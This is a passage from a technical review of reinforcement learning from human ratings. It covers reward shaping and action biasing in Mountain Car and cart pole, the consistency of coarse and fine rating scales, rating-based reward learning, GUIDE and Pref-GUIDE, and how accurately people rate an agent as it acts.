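R + β[γĤ(s′, a′) − Ĥ(s, a)] + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

The term with β is look-ahead advice with βĤ as the potential, and Q augmentation also adds βĤ when the agent chooses an action. Knox and Stone note that the two are equivalent if there are finitely many states and actions and the agent's choices don't change when all the values in a state rise by the same amount. If the agent stores a separate value for each state and action, it then behaves like an ordinary learner whose action values started βĤ higher. Experience corrects those starting values, so β doesn't need to shrink. Mountain Car has infinitely many states, so the equivalence doesn't strictly hold there.

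So far, the potential has stayed fixed. A trainer who keeps rating changes Ĥ, and a designer may also want to reduce its weight during an episode. The survey describes a 2012 result by Devlin and Kudenko that allows for this, provided each potential enters the sum with the value it had when the agent was in that state:

F = γΦₖ₊₁(s′) − Φₖ(s)

Multiplying the usual formula by a shrinking weight can break the cancellation. If the weight starts at 1 and halves after every step, the extra rewards in the example add up to 1.5 on the short route and about −1.06 on the long one. If the weight is part of the potential, both routes get 2 as before. Replay buffers create a similar risk, because an agent that stores a step and later updates the potential of only one of the step's two states also breaks the cancellation.

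Other researchers tried to make any advice safe, even if it isn't expressed as a potential. In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed learning a second value function from the advice and using it as the potential. They claimed that this left the best policy unchanged, but Behboudian and colleagues later showed that it doesn't always. In their tests, correcting the error removed much of the method's benefit. Their alternative, PIES (Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping), leaves the reward alone. Like action biasing with a shrinking β, it uses the advice only when choosing actions and gradually reduces its influence to zero. Under its stated conditions, the agent eventually finds a best policy even if the advice is misleading.

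### Mountain Car and cart pole

Knox and Stone (2012) compared each technique with two baselines: Sarsa(λ) alone and a policy that takes the action with the highest predicted rating. They measured reward over the whole run and at its end. A technique succeeded fully only if it beat both baselines on both measures.

For Mountain Car, they used rating models from two people in the 2009 study, a typical trainer and the best of the nineteen, and ran each agent at least 40 times for 500 episodes. The new task was *cart pole*, in which the agent moves a cart to balance a pole on it and earns +1 for each step the pole stays up. One of the researchers trained its rating model.

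| Technique | Mountain Car | Cart pole |
|---|---|---|
| Action biasing | Full success | Full success |
| Control sharing | Full success | Full success |
| Q augmentation | Beat Sarsa(λ) on both measures and the rating-only policy at the end | Full success, but significantly worse than action biasing and control sharing |
| Reward shaping | Beat Sarsa(λ) on both measures and the rating-only policy at the end | No significant difference from Sarsa(λ) |

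Knox and Stone found that techniques worked better the more directly they affected the choice of actions, and worse the more they affected the updates to Q. Q augmentation does both, and its performance fell in between. Knox and Stone explain that extra reward is supposed to guide exploration, but reward shaping does this only indirectly, by changing the reward the agent learns from. Action biasing and control sharing guide the agent to promising actions and let it learn their true values from the task.

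The results fit this explanation, although four techniques in two simple tasks can't establish a general rule. The version of reward shaping tested added the predicted ratings directly to the reward, so the results don't count against potential-based shaping. Q augmentation, the technique closest to look-ahead advice, did better than that version.

The ratings did more than speed up learning. In 2010, most of the combinations that finished ahead of Sarsa(λ) after 500 episodes were also ahead after 1,000. By the last 100 of those 500 episodes, the techniques that reduced β had brought it below a thousandth of its original value, so their lead must have come from what the agents learned earlier, while the ratings still guided them.

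### Starting values and the size of β

Knox and Stone found in 2010 that the agent's initial action values made a large difference. Every return in Mountain Car is negative, so initial values of 0 are too optimistic. Trying an action lowers its value, which makes untried actions look better. This helps an ordinary learner explore. But ratings steer the agent toward good actions, so those lose their inflated values first and the bad actions start to look better. The agent can correct this only by trying the bad actions too.

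When they started the values at about −120, roughly the return of a good policy, actions that were part of a better drive gained value when the agent tried them. Nearly every combination worked better with these low values, although Sarsa(λ) on its own worked better with optimistic ones. The 2012 experiments used low starting values in both tasks, which could have put the Sarsa(λ) baseline at a disadvantage. This isn't a serious problem for Mountain Car, because in 2010 all four techniques also earned more over the whole run than Sarsa(λ) with optimistic values. Knox and Stone made no such comparison for cart pole.

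The table above also shows each technique at its best β, which a designer wouldn't know in advance. Knox and Stone therefore tested a range of values. They compared how badly each technique did at its worst β, how wide its range of helpful values was, and whether any single value worked in both tasks. Action biasing and control sharing did best, with no clear winner between them, followed by Q augmentation and then reward shaping.

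The right value of β depends partly on the units of the task reward. For action biasing, the highest effective values were around 100 in Mountain Car and 200 in cart pole. Predicted ratings usually lay between −2 and 2. At β = 100, a difference of 1 between two predicted ratings outweighs any difference in task return smaller than 100, which is about the size of the return from an entire good Mountain Car episode, so the ratings determine almost every action early on. In control sharing, β is a probability, so it doesn't have to convert ratings into the units of the task reward.

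### Letting the trainer step in at any time

A trainer may want to correct an agent that is already learning from the task reward. If the schedule only reduces β, the trainer's influence could be nearly gone by the time they step in. The trainer may also have rated only some situations, and Ĥ is less reliable in the others.

Thomaz and Breazeal had already built an agent that learned from ratings and task reward at once, in a virtual kitchen. It added each rating to the task reward at that moment and did not learn to predict ratings. Knox and Stone kept a model that predicts ratings and made β depend on how recently the trainer had trained the agent in similar situations.

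Their method keeps a number eᵢ between 0 and 1, called a trace, for each feature of the state and action. The trainer presses a button to start and stop training. While training is on, each trace rises according to how active its feature is:

eᵢ ← min(1, eᵢ + 0.2fᵢ)

While training is off, every trace shrinks by a constant factor at each step. When the agent chooses an action, β is the average of the traces, weighted by the features that are active now and multiplied by a maximum c:

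β = c (e₁f₁ + e₂f₂ + …) / (f₁ + f₂ + …)

Suppose there are two features with traces of 0.9 and 0.1, and c is 100. In a state where the features are 0.8 and 0.2, β is 100 × (0.72 + 0.02) = 74. In a state where they are 0.1 and 0.9, β is 100 × (0.09 + 0.09) = 18. So the ratings have much more influence in states like those the trainer has recently rated. If the trainer leaves, all the traces fade and the agent goes back to learning from the task's reward alone.

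The gradual rise in β is a compromise. The agent should respond quickly, so that the trainer can see an effect and learn how to teach. But if it dropped its existing policy at once, the trainer couldn't praise the parts that already worked. Control sharing has the further problem that it switches abruptly between two policies, which makes the agent's behaviour erratic and hard to rate.

One of the researchers trained agents in both tasks, starting either at the first episode or later, after 20 episodes of Mountain Car or 25 of cart pole. Each combination of task, technique and starting time had only three runs, too few for statistical significance. Action biasing and control sharing both did better than Sarsa(λ) throughout. The weakest result came from control sharing in cart pole with a late start, which still earned almost twice as much reward as Sarsa(λ).

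Starting training at the first episode gave the best results over the whole run. To test whether an agent's earlier learning was worth keeping, Knox and Stone also compared the agents over the same number of episodes, counted from the start of each agent's training. The agents with earlier learning did better in three of four comparisons and about equally well in the other, although they received fewer episodes of training. Knox and Stone say that this conclusively shows the benefit of training after some learning from the task reward. That claim is too strong for three runs per group and a trainer who had helped design the method, but the results suggest that a trainer needn't restart an agent that has already learned something.

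Sridharan, in work that Knox and Stone describe, adjusted β differently, raising it when the agent's own policy agreed with the rating model. This rule is cautious because it gives the ratings less weight where they would change the agent's behaviour most.

### Choosing a technique during learning

Yu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Shaping Strategies in Human-in-the-loop Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, doubted that any one technique is best everywhere. They suggested that guiding actions directly may have an advantage only when the person makes few mistakes and has enough influence on the agent. Their algorithm therefore chooses among the same four techniques while it learns.

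Each technique has a score, which starts at 0. At the start of an episode, the agent picks a technique at random, with higher scores making a technique more likely, and uses it until the episode ends. It then updates all four scores, including those of techniques it didn't use:

wᵢ ← wᵢ + τ pᵢ (R − wᵢ)

R is the episode's total task reward and τ is a step size. The share pᵢ measures how likely technique i would have been to choose the same actions, compared with the other techniques. If the total reward is 100 and action biasing has a share of 0.6, then with τ = 0.1 its score rises from 0 to 6. The score of a technique with a share of 0.05 rises only to 0.5.

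The agent can therefore learn about several techniques from one episode, but it may also settle on one very quickly. With the settings Yu and colleagues chose, a technique that scores one point higher than another is about 148 times as likely to be selected. In their version of Pac-Man, a win adds 500 points and a loss subtracts 500, so small differences would be rare unless the scores were rescaled.

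They tested the algorithm in Pac-Man and cart pole with simulated and real trainers, and report that it compared well with agents that used a single technique. The algorithm doesn't choose the weight β, which they set to 1 for all four techniques and reduced steadily over the run. They also represented each piece of advice as a positive number for the best action and an equal negative number for all the others. A trainer has to know the best action to give such advice, so it was closer to a recommendation than to a rating.

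### Which methods count as reward shaping?

The August 2026 survey uses "reward shaping" only for methods that add something to the task reward, and classifies other methods by what they do to that reward.

| Class | What happens to the task reward | Rating methods the survey lists |
|---|---|---|
| Additive shaping | It stays, with an extra term | None |
| Reward replacement | A learned or generated reward takes its place | TAMER, Deep TAMER |
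| Redistribution or relabelling | The agent spreads it over earlier steps or recalculates it for another goal | None |
| Reward-adjacent guidance | It stays the same, and the guidance acts elsewhere | Advise, COACH |

The distinction matters because the theorem on potentials applies directly only to additive shaping. TAMER has no task reward, so it has no best policy for that reward to preserve, and any guarantee for Advise or COACH needs a separate proof. COACH doesn't fit its class perfectly because its original form learned from ratings alone, with no task reward to leave unchanged.

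By the same definitions, Knox and Stone's reward shaping is additive, while action biasing and control sharing are guidance. The survey lists none of the four. It counts 21 methods that revise an additive reward during learning, and none uses live human feedback to do so. But the survey covers representative methods and isn't based on a systematic search, so its count doesn't show that no such methods exist. Thomaz and Breazeal's agent, for example, added live ratings to its reward, and GUIDE does too.

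The survey recommends learning a potential instead of a reward, because a potential can draw on any source of information without changing the goal. Knox and Stone tried this with ratings, but it had little effect, probably because their trainers had judged actions rather than states. In work the survey describes, Okudo and Yamada (2021) asked users to name intermediate states that the agent should pass through. This information is closer to what a potential requires, and the program turned the states into one.

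## How fine should the rating scale be, and how consistent are the numbers?

A scale of about three to seven steps seems fine enough for most learners, and inconsistent ratings do more harm than coarse ones. The evidence comes from a few experiments with robots and machine translation, some with simulated raters. Knox and Stone gave their trainers two keys, but a person could instead give a mark out of ten or move a pointer between −1 and 1.

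| Scale | Most information per rating | What it can express |
|---|---|---|
| Good or bad | 1 bit | Approval or disapproval |
| Bad, neutral or good | 1.58 bits | Indifference as well |
| Five points | 2.32 bits | Roughly how good or how bad |
| 0 to 10 | 3.46 bits | Smaller differences between two good performances |
| Continuous | No fixed limit | Any difference the person notices |

These maximums assume that people use every value equally often and never make mistakes. If someone's 7 could as easily have been a 6 or an 8, much of the extra information is noise. *FRESH* (2020) uses good/bad labels because most people find them easier to give than numbers. It also adds "not sure" and "skip" buttons, which don't affect training. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi cite earlier findings that people's numerical rewards are usually not optimal.

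### The same clips twice

In *From "Thumbs Up" to "10 out of 10"*, Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023) measured how consistently people use the two kinds of scale. They recruited 90 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to watch 200 three-second clips of a robot arm trying to press a green button. Half clicked "good" or "bad" after each clip, and the other half chose a number from 0 to 10. The last 100 clips were the same as the first 100, but nobody told the workers.

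The table shows how often people agreed with their own earlier rating. The last column, which isn't from the study, gives the agreement expected from someone who rates at random, with every value equally likely.

| Scale | What counts as agreement | Average self-agreement | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good or bad | Same answer | 76.3% | 50% |
| 0 to 10 | Same number | 25.2% | 9% |
| 0 to 10 | Within 1 | 58.2% | 26% |
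| 0 to 10 | Within 2 | 77.7% | 40% |

Yu and colleagues conclude that the finer scale is about as consistent as two buttons once small mismatches are allowed. A tolerance of 2 is generous, since a 5 then agrees with anything from 3 to 7. But chance agreement is still less likely than with two buttons, so the tolerance alone doesn't explain the result. People placed a repeated clip at roughly the same point on the scale, though seldom at the exact number. The finer scale also took almost no extra time, with both groups averaging between 29 and 30 minutes.

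Ratings also drifted between the two halves, with the average changing by more than 5% of the scale for 74 of the 90 people. The clips were identical, so this can't be explained by trainers raising their standards as an agent improves, which they often do. In fact, 48 people became more generous and only 26 became harsher. The change was statistically significant for 15 of the 45 people who used two buttons and 27 of the 45 who used numbers. A finer scale reveals smaller shifts, which may explain some of that gap.

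Ratings varied even more between people than within one person's own ratings. On average, a person's ratings differed significantly from those of 58% of the others in the two-button group and 84% in the number group. Yu and colleagues found no significant difference between the two kinds of rating in how well they matched the robot's action values, its advantages or the ranking of its actions.

### Turning marks out of ten into praise and blame

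A rating out of ten doesn't show where approval begins, since one person might give a 6 to a clumsy movement and another might give a 6 to a good one. The steps may also be uneven, because someone can see a bigger difference between 5 and 7 than between 3 and 5.

Yu and colleagues' filter, STEADY (Stabilizing TEacher Assessment DYnamics), uses each person's own ratings to set the dividing line between positive and negative. It splits the first 20 ratings at their average into a positive group and a negative group, then adds each later rating to whichever group leaves the two further apart. It gives more weight to ratings far from the opposite group and less to ratings that lie between the two. For someone who only uses the numbers from 5 to 9, a 5 can therefore count as strong criticism.

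To test the filter, the researchers trained a TAMER agent on each person's recorded ratings and ran it ten times on the real robot. The return could range from −50 to 14.

| Ratings the agent learned from | Average return compared with STEADY |
|---|---|
| Good/bad labels | 4.22 lower |
| Marks above 5 as good, the rest as bad | 4.99 lower |
| Marks minus 5 | 5.12 lower |
| Marks above the average of a 20-rating window as good, the rest as bad | 6.07 lower |

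Good/bad labels therefore did slightly better than any simple treatment of the finer marks. The extra detail helped only after the filter adjusted for each person's rating habits. The experiment used one easy task, and the researchers designed the filter after studying the same ratings, so the filter still needs to be tested on new people and tasks.

### Coarse steps, random errors and harsh raters

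Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*, tested how much different kinds of error in the score affect learning. Their system translated a sentence and received a single score, without seeing a correct translation. The score came from BLEU, an automatic measure of how many words and phrases a translation shares with a human reference translation. The researchers then distorted the scores in three ways.

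To imitate a coarse scale, they rounded a score s between 0 and 1 to the nearest of g + 1 levels:

s′ = round(g·s) / g

To imitate harsh or lenient raters, they raised the score to a power, s′ = s^ρ, which lowers scores between 0 and 1 when ρ is above 1 and raises them when ρ is below 1. Finally, they imitated random disagreement by drawing each rating from a bell curve centred on the true score, with a width fitted to crowdworkers' ratings of 7,200 translated sentences. People agreed about very good and very bad translations but disagreed widely about those in between. A translation with an average of 50 out of 100 could easily get anything from 20 to 80.

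Suppose translation A deserves 0.34 and translation B deserves 0.42. The formulas give these ratings:

| Rater | A | B | Effect on the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.34 | 0.42 | Correct |
| Six levels (g = 5) | 0.4 | 0.4 | Tie |
| Two levels (g = 1) | 0 | 0 | Tie |
| Harsh (ρ = 2) | 0.12 | 0.18 | Correct |
| Lenient (ρ = 0.5) | 0.58 | 0.65 | Correct |
| Random, as variable as people | 0.34 ± 0.22 | 0.42 ± 0.27 | Wrong about 41% of the time |

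With undistorted scores, training raised the average BLEU score by 2.82 points for German to English and 1.08 for Chinese to English. Rounding the scores made no difference as long as the scale had at least six levels. With fewer levels the gain shrank, though the system still improved with only two. Random errors as large as those in human ratings cut the gain by about 30%, and larger errors cut it much further. With most harsh or lenient raters, the system kept at least 90% of the gain. The main exception was a harsh rater simulated by raising each score to the fourth power, which turns 0.3 into 0.008. This cut the gain for Chinese to English by 35%.

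Harshness does little damage in this simulation because a consistently harsh rater still puts the translations in the right order. But each simulation used a single ρ. In a real crowd, a lenient rater might give A 0.58 while a harsh one gives B 0.18, which reverses the order. Nguyen and colleagues also made the random errors independent, so they partly cancel out over many ratings, whereas a person's consistent dislike of a certain style of translation would not.

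### Five points or pairs of translations

*Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler, 2018) followed an earlier project that Kreutzer had worked on, in which a system failed to learn from online shoppers' star ratings. The researchers suspected that those ratings were unreliable. In the new study, 16 university students rated 800 translations of German TED talks on a five-point scale, from "very bad" to "very good". Another 14 saw the same translations in 400 pairs and chose the better one in each pair or "no preference". Both groups rated some items twice.

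The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

| | Agreement between people | Agreement with oneself |
|---|---|---|
| Five-point ratings | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| Five-point ratings, standardised | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Choices between two translations | 0.24 | 0.51 |

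All of these values are low. People were more consistent with themselves when choosing between two translations, but with so few raters the difference wasn't significant.

*Standardising* a rating means subtracting the person's average, m, and dividing by their standard deviation, s, which measures how widely their ratings vary:

z = (rating − m) / s

Suppose one student's ratings average 4 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and another's average 2.5 with a standard deviation of 1. Subtracting each student's average and dividing by their standard deviation turns a 4 from the first student into 0 and a 4 from the second into +1.5. This correction significantly improved agreement on the five-point scale. Kreutzer and colleagues had no such correction for choices between pairs.

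Standardising works well here because everyone rated the same translations. It is riskier when each trainer watches a different agent, since a trainer's higher average may reflect a better agent.

Dropping inconsistent raters helped more. After standardising, the eight students who were most consistent with themselves on the five-point scale had an agreement of 0.51 with each other. Keeping only the five most consistent people in the other group raised its agreement to 0.39. But the researchers chose the cutoffs after seeing the results, and a consistent rater can make the same mistake every time.

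### What a translation system learned from each

Kreutzer and colleagues then trained two models to predict the quality of new translations. One learned the standardised five-point ratings by regression. The other learned from the choices, using the *Bradley–Terry model*, which assigns each translation a reward r and gives the probability that people prefer the first of two as

P(1 preferred to 2) = e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂)

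The probability that a person chooses the first option is 0.5 if the rewards are equal and about 0.73 if the first reward is higher by 1. Training adjusts the rewards until these probabilities match people's choices. Since 800 translations aren't many, both models also learned from about 90,000 automatically scored translations.

The researchers compared the predictions with the number of edits needed to turn each translation into a reference translation. They then used each model's predictions as the reward for a translation system. The table gives the strength of the correlation, where 1 would be perfect, and the system's final BLEU score. It also shows the results when automatic scores replaced the human judgements.

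| Feedback | Correlation | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 27.0 |
| Five-point ratings by people | 0.22 | 28.1 |
| Choices by people | 0.13 | 27.8 |
| Simulated ratings | 0.26 | 28.2 |
| Simulated choices | 0.13 | 27.8 |

Learning directly from the 800 rated translations, without a model to predict ratings, raised BLEU only to 27.5. Predicted ratings helped because they let the system learn from new translations that nobody had rated.

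Kreutzer and colleagues conclude that reliable ratings lead to better reward models. The table only partly supports this, because the gap between ratings and choices was just as clear without any human error. The advantage of ratings probably comes more from information that a choice leaves out, such as how good each translation is. The system learned from a stored set of ratings, so the experiment doesn't show how people would rate a system that was changing as they watched.

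### Helping people to be consistent

An interface can reduce drift by reminding people of their earlier ratings. *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores* (2023) shows the rater four clips they have already scored, along with the scores. The model rates two of them about as good as the new clip, and the other two contain similar movements. The person can change the old scores or skip the new clip. In a very small test with a simulated button-pressing robot, about 300 scores were enough to train a good policy, but the test didn't isolate the effect of the reminders.

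Asking people to estimate a robot's progress instead of rating it may also make their numbers more consistent. *How Much Progress Did I Make?* (2024) compares ordinary numerical ratings with estimates of how far the robot has got with its task. For failed attempts, the standard deviation across people was 28.3 for ratings and 15.6 for progress estimates. The estimates also showed whether the robot had finished, which ratings didn't. But they measure something different from ratings, and won't necessarily reflect that a robot finished its task clumsily.

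Raters can also use a finer scale to compare two behaviours. In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021), people moved a slider between two robot trajectories to show how strongly they preferred one. The robot learned better from the slider than from simple choices between trajectories, although users found choosing slightly easier.

### Predicting a class instead of a number

A learner can also avoid deciding how far apart "bad", "neutral" and "good" are. In *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (White, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a person watches a short clip and puts it in one of n classes. The learner's reward model assigns a reward to every step of the clip. The learner adds up these rewards, with discounting, and rescales the totals for the rated clips so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1.

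The learner then places boundaries between the classes. Suppose a person has called five clips bad, three neutral and two good. The learner sorts all ten by predicted total, from lowest to highest. It puts the first boundary halfway between the fifth and sixth totals, and the second halfway between the eighth and ninth. A harsh rater who seldom says "good" therefore gets a small "good" class, and nobody has to decide how many points "good" is worth.

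The probability that the person puts a clip with total R in class i is proportional to

e^(−k (R − Bᵢ)(R − Bᵢ₊₁))

where Bᵢ and Bᵢ₊₁ are the boundaries of the class and k sets how sharply the classes are separated. The product in the exponent is negative only when R lies between the two boundaries, so that class gets the highest probability. With boundaries at 0, 0.5, 0.8 and 1, a k of 10 and a predicted total of 0.6, the probabilities are 25% for bad, 55% for neutral and 20% for good. If the person actually chose "good", training changes the reward model to make that answer more likely, mainly by raising the clip's predicted total. An ordinary reinforcement learner then uses the model as its reward.

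White and colleagues tested different numbers of rating classes with simulated ratings. For a simulated walking robot, more classes worked better, and five or six outperformed pairwise choices. For a four-legged robot, two or three classes outperformed pairwise choices, but adding more made performance worse. The researchers suspect this happened because they spaced the boundaries between the simulated ratings evenly.

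In one test, one of the researchers rated clips of a running robot using scales of two to eight classes, with three runs per scale. Three to seven classes worked better than two or eight. This agrees with Nguyen and colleagues' finding that six levels were enough, but one expert rater and three runs per scale can't establish the best number for other people.

White and colleagues also report that people found rating less demanding and less frustrating than choosing between clips. In Kreutzer and colleagues' study, students found choosing between translations easier on average, scoring it 5.69 on a scale from 1 (very difficult) to 10 (very easy), compared with 4.8 for rating them. Which format is easier probably depends on the material, since it is hard to choose between two similar translations and hard to rate a long sentence with one serious mistake.

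At least two later methods build on rating-based learning. Wu, White and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings*, combine predicting the class with predicting a number, and report better results than earlier rating-based methods. *Reward Learning through* (2026) also uses ratings in several classes, partly because comparisons may take more of people's time. Neither deals directly with drift in a person's ratings. The original method doesn't either, since it sets one group of boundaries for all of a person's ratings, so a "good" counts the same in the first minute as in the last.

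### GUIDE: a rating at every step

Zhang and colleagues' GUIDE collects ratings on a continuous scale from −1 to 1 while the agent acts. The trainer hovers a mouse pointer over a window, and the pointer's position gives a rating for every decision the agent makes. To account for the trainer's delay, GUIDE shifts each rating back in time by 2 seconds for bowling and 1 second for the other two games, then adds the rating to the task reward.

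The sum goes to DDPG (Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for actions that can take any value. Meanwhile, a second network learns to predict the trainer's ratings from what the agent sees and does. When the trainer leaves, this network supplies the ratings so the agent can keep learning. To keep the network from memorising individual ratings, the researchers set aside one in five trajectories and ended its training when its predictions for those stopped improving.

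Fifty people with no knowledge of the tasks or algorithms trained agents on the three games from *CREW*. The agents saw only images.

| Game | What the agent chooses | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Bowling | Starting position, where the ball begins to curve, and direction | Number of pins hit after each roll |
| Find Treasure | The next point to move to in a partly hidden maze | +10 for the treasure, −1 per step |
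| Hide-and-Seek | The next point to move to while chasing an opponent | +10 for catching the opponent, −1 per step |

GUIDE uses raw ratings as rewards with a discount factor of 0.99, a combination that led to loops in Knox and Stone's experiments. In the two maze games, the task reward prevents loops because each step carries a penalty of 1 and a rating can add at most 1, so going in circles never earns a net positive reward. A smaller penalty or a wider rating scale could bring the loops back.

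Zhang and colleagues planned ten minutes of human ratings, then ten more minutes with the learned stand-in. (*Pref-GUIDE*, which reuses the data, reports five minutes of human ratings for bowling.) They compared GUIDE with two autonomous learners, DDPG and SAC (Soft Actor-Critic), and with the continuous-action version of Deep TAMER. For the two maze games, they also gave DDPG a hand-designed reward for exploring and for getting close to the target, to estimate the best GUIDE could do.

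In bowling, all the methods performed about equally well. In the maze games, agents trained by the fifteen people who scored best on the cognitive tests had success rates up to 30% higher than DDPG's and up to 50% higher than Deep TAMER's. With all fifty trainers, GUIDE still beat Deep TAMER by up to 40 percentage points. It also reached the autonomous learners' final performance in half the time. The trained agents uncovered more of the treasure maze early in training, which suggests that ratings helped them explore.

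These results show that GUIDE as a whole works, but not that a continuous scale is better than buttons. Deep TAMER used discrete ratings, but it also differed from GUIDE in not using the task reward and in taking only the next rating into account. Zhang and colleagues didn't test GUIDE with good/bad buttons. They assessed the stand-in mainly by looking at its predictions for a few new trajectories, so it's also unclear how much it contributed during the second ten minutes.

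### Pref-GUIDE: comparisons within five seconds

The stand-in learns by regression, which assumes that the same behaviour deserves the same number throughout training. *Pref-GUIDE* questions this assumption. It uses an image-processing network to pick out similar-looking clips in GUIDE's own data, and finds that the same trainer often rated them very differently at different times. The pattern was clearer in the maze games than in bowling. *Pref-GUIDE* attributes it to trainers' changing standards, but random errors would produce a similar pattern.

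Their method trains the stand-in on comparisons instead. It takes a window of ten consecutive ratings, about five seconds, and assumes the trainer's standards stay the same within it. The ten rated clips form 45 pairs, and in each pair the clip with the higher rating counts as preferred. If the ratings differ by less than 5% of the full range (0.1 on GUIDE's scale), the pair counts as a tie with a label of 0.5. The window then moves forward by one rating. A Bradley–Terry model learns a reward from all the pairs.

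Suppose a trainer rates clip X 0.6 and clip Y 0.2 early in training. Later, with higher standards, the same trainer rates a better clip, Z, only 0.3 and another clip, W, 0.25.

| Pair | Regression on the ratings | Comparison within windows |
|---|---|---|
| X and Y, both early | X is better by 0.4 | X is better |
| Z and W, both late | Z is better by 0.05 | Tie |
| X and Z, early and late | X is better by 0.3, which is wrong | No comparison |

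A regression model that fits the ratings closely wrongly ranks X above Z. The windows never produce that wrong label, but they don't directly provide the right one, so the model has to infer the order from what the clips have in common. If X beat Y because the agent moved closer to the treasure, and it moved closer still in Z, the model may correctly rank Z highest. If Z shows something new, the comparisons may not show whether it is better than X.

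A continuous scale is useful even if its exact numbers aren't reliable. If the trainer had used good/bad buttons and called seven of the ten clips good, only 21 of the 45 pairs would have a preferred clip, and the other 24 would be ties. Finer ratings can also rank the seven good clips, as long as the differences are large enough to be meaningful.

The time window also differs from the one that did worst in Yu and colleagues' experiment. Their version labelled every rating above the recent average good and the rest bad, so it labelled some moves bad even during a run of excellent ones. A comparison, by contrast, shows only that one move was better than another. *STAIR* (2025) gives another reason to choose pairs carefully, using the example of a robot that has to close a window. Comparing a clip of the window already closed with one of the arm still closing it teaches the robot little about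 how to close it. A short time window makes such mismatches less likely but can't rule them out.

### Pooling fifty people's models

*Pref-GUIDE* also has a voting version. It first trains a separate reward model for each of the fifty trainers. All fifty models then compare every pair of clips, including pairs from other people's sessions. A model contributes 1 if it scores the first clip higher, 0 if it scores the second higher and 0.5 for a near-tie, and the label is the average. If 35 models score the first clip higher, 10 score the second higher and 5 produce near-ties, the label is (35 + 2.5) / 50 = 0.75. A final reward model learns from these labels, so a narrow majority counts as weaker evidence than near-unanimity.

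Both versions start from agents that people had already trained with GUIDE and change only what happens after the person leaves. That phase lasted 15 minutes for bowling and 50 minutes for each maze game.

| Method | Fifteen trainers with the best test scores | All fifty trainers |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons from one person | Better than GUIDE in all three games | Slightly worse than GUIDE in Find Treasure |
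| Voting | Best of all | Best of all |

In the two maze games, voting even beat the hand-designed reward that Zhang and colleagues had used to estimate the best possible result. In further tests with the fifteen best-scoring trainers, removing either the time window or the tie margin made the one-person version worse.

The failure in Find Treasure shows the limit of comparing within windows, which can remove a slow change in someone's standards but not careless or random ratings. Such ratings can put two neighbouring clips in the wrong order. Voting reduces those errors by averaging over people, but it uses fifty people's ratings while each GUIDE agent learns from one person's, so comparing it with GUIDE is unequal. A fairer baseline is a single model trained on everyone's comparisons. That model did well in bowling, but voting did better in both maze games, so how people's judgements were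 combined mattered as well as the amount of data.

Voting suits these games because all the trainers wanted the same thing, to find the treasure or catch the opponent. Where people want different things from an agent, the average of their preferences may not suit any of them. *Pref-GUIDE* also uses the same five-second window and 5% margin for everyone, which could be a problem. It suggests a short warm-up session to choose settings for each person, but doesn't test this.

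## What does a person need to see to rate a policy while it acts?

To rate an agent accurately while it acts, a person needs enough time to judge and needs to see the situation, the agent's action and some effect of the rating. Knowing how to do the task isn't enough, since Bignold and colleagues' raters knew the solution to Mountain Car but their ratings were correct no more than about half the time.

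### From the screen to the agent

In Mountain Car, a trainer can see the state by watching the car, but the action is harder to see. A car rolling right keeps rolling right for a while after the agent starts to accelerate left, so its motion doesn't show the agent's latest action. A trainer who judged by motion alone might press "yes" because the car was heading for the goal, even though the agent was braking. Bignold and colleagues therefore drew a blue block inside the red car to show whether the agent was accelerating left, accelerating right or doing neither.

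At each step, the trainer had 500 milliseconds to press a key and could lengthen or shorten this window by 25%. Knox and Stone put the minimum human response time at 200 milliseconds, which leaves 300 to compare the block with the car's direction and decide. Even a response that requires no judgement can take longer than 500 milliseconds. In *Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Human Control and Feedback*, Mathewson and Pilarski (2017) had 13 people flex a wrist whenever a simulated robot bent its arm. They estimated the delay at about 660 milliseconds, even though the movement was regular. If a rating takes that long, a key press meant for one step of Mountain Car will usually arrive during the next.

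The available keys limit what a trainer can express. In the Mountain Car study, half of the participants had "yes" and "no" keys for the agent's last action, and the other half had "left" and "right" keys for its next one. Both groups could also do nothing.

Finally, the trainer watches for a response. Trainers who recommended an action saw the effect at once, because the agent always took that action. A "yes" only added 1 to the reward, which, at the study's learning rate of 0.25, made the action's estimated value 0.25 higher than it would have been without the rating. If another action still had a higher value, the car behaved as before, and the trainer couldn't tell whether the agent had not received the rating or needed more ratings.

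### Ten raters and ten advisers

The participants were 20 university students with no machine learning experience, ten in each group. After a five-minute introduction, each student trained one agent for a single episode, stopping when the agent seemed to have learned or when they got tired of it. Bignold and colleagues gave the agents a low learning rate so that they wouldn't solve the task too quickly on their own.

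The study used Mountain Car because its best policy was known, so every key press could be checked. A recommendation was accurate if it named the best action for that state, and a rating was accurate if it approved the best action or rejected any other action.

| Measure | Advisers compared with raters | Test result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the advice | Almost twice as high | t = 14.58 |
| Number of steps with advice | More than twice as many | p = 0.037 |
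| Share of steps with advice | Almost twice as high | p = 0.110 |
| How well the agent seemed to follow advice | Higher | p = 0.115 |
| Own understanding of the task, before training | Lower | p = 0.054 |
| Own understanding of the task, after training | About the same | p = 0.698 |

Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so the raters were right at most about half the time, which is no better than pressing "yes" and "no" at random. Griffith and colleagues' Advise algorithm would learn nothing from such labels.

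On average, 66% of ratings were positive. The share ranged from 57% to 100% across people, so at least one person never pressed "no". Bignold and colleagues think this suggests that people prefer to comment on actions they consider correct.

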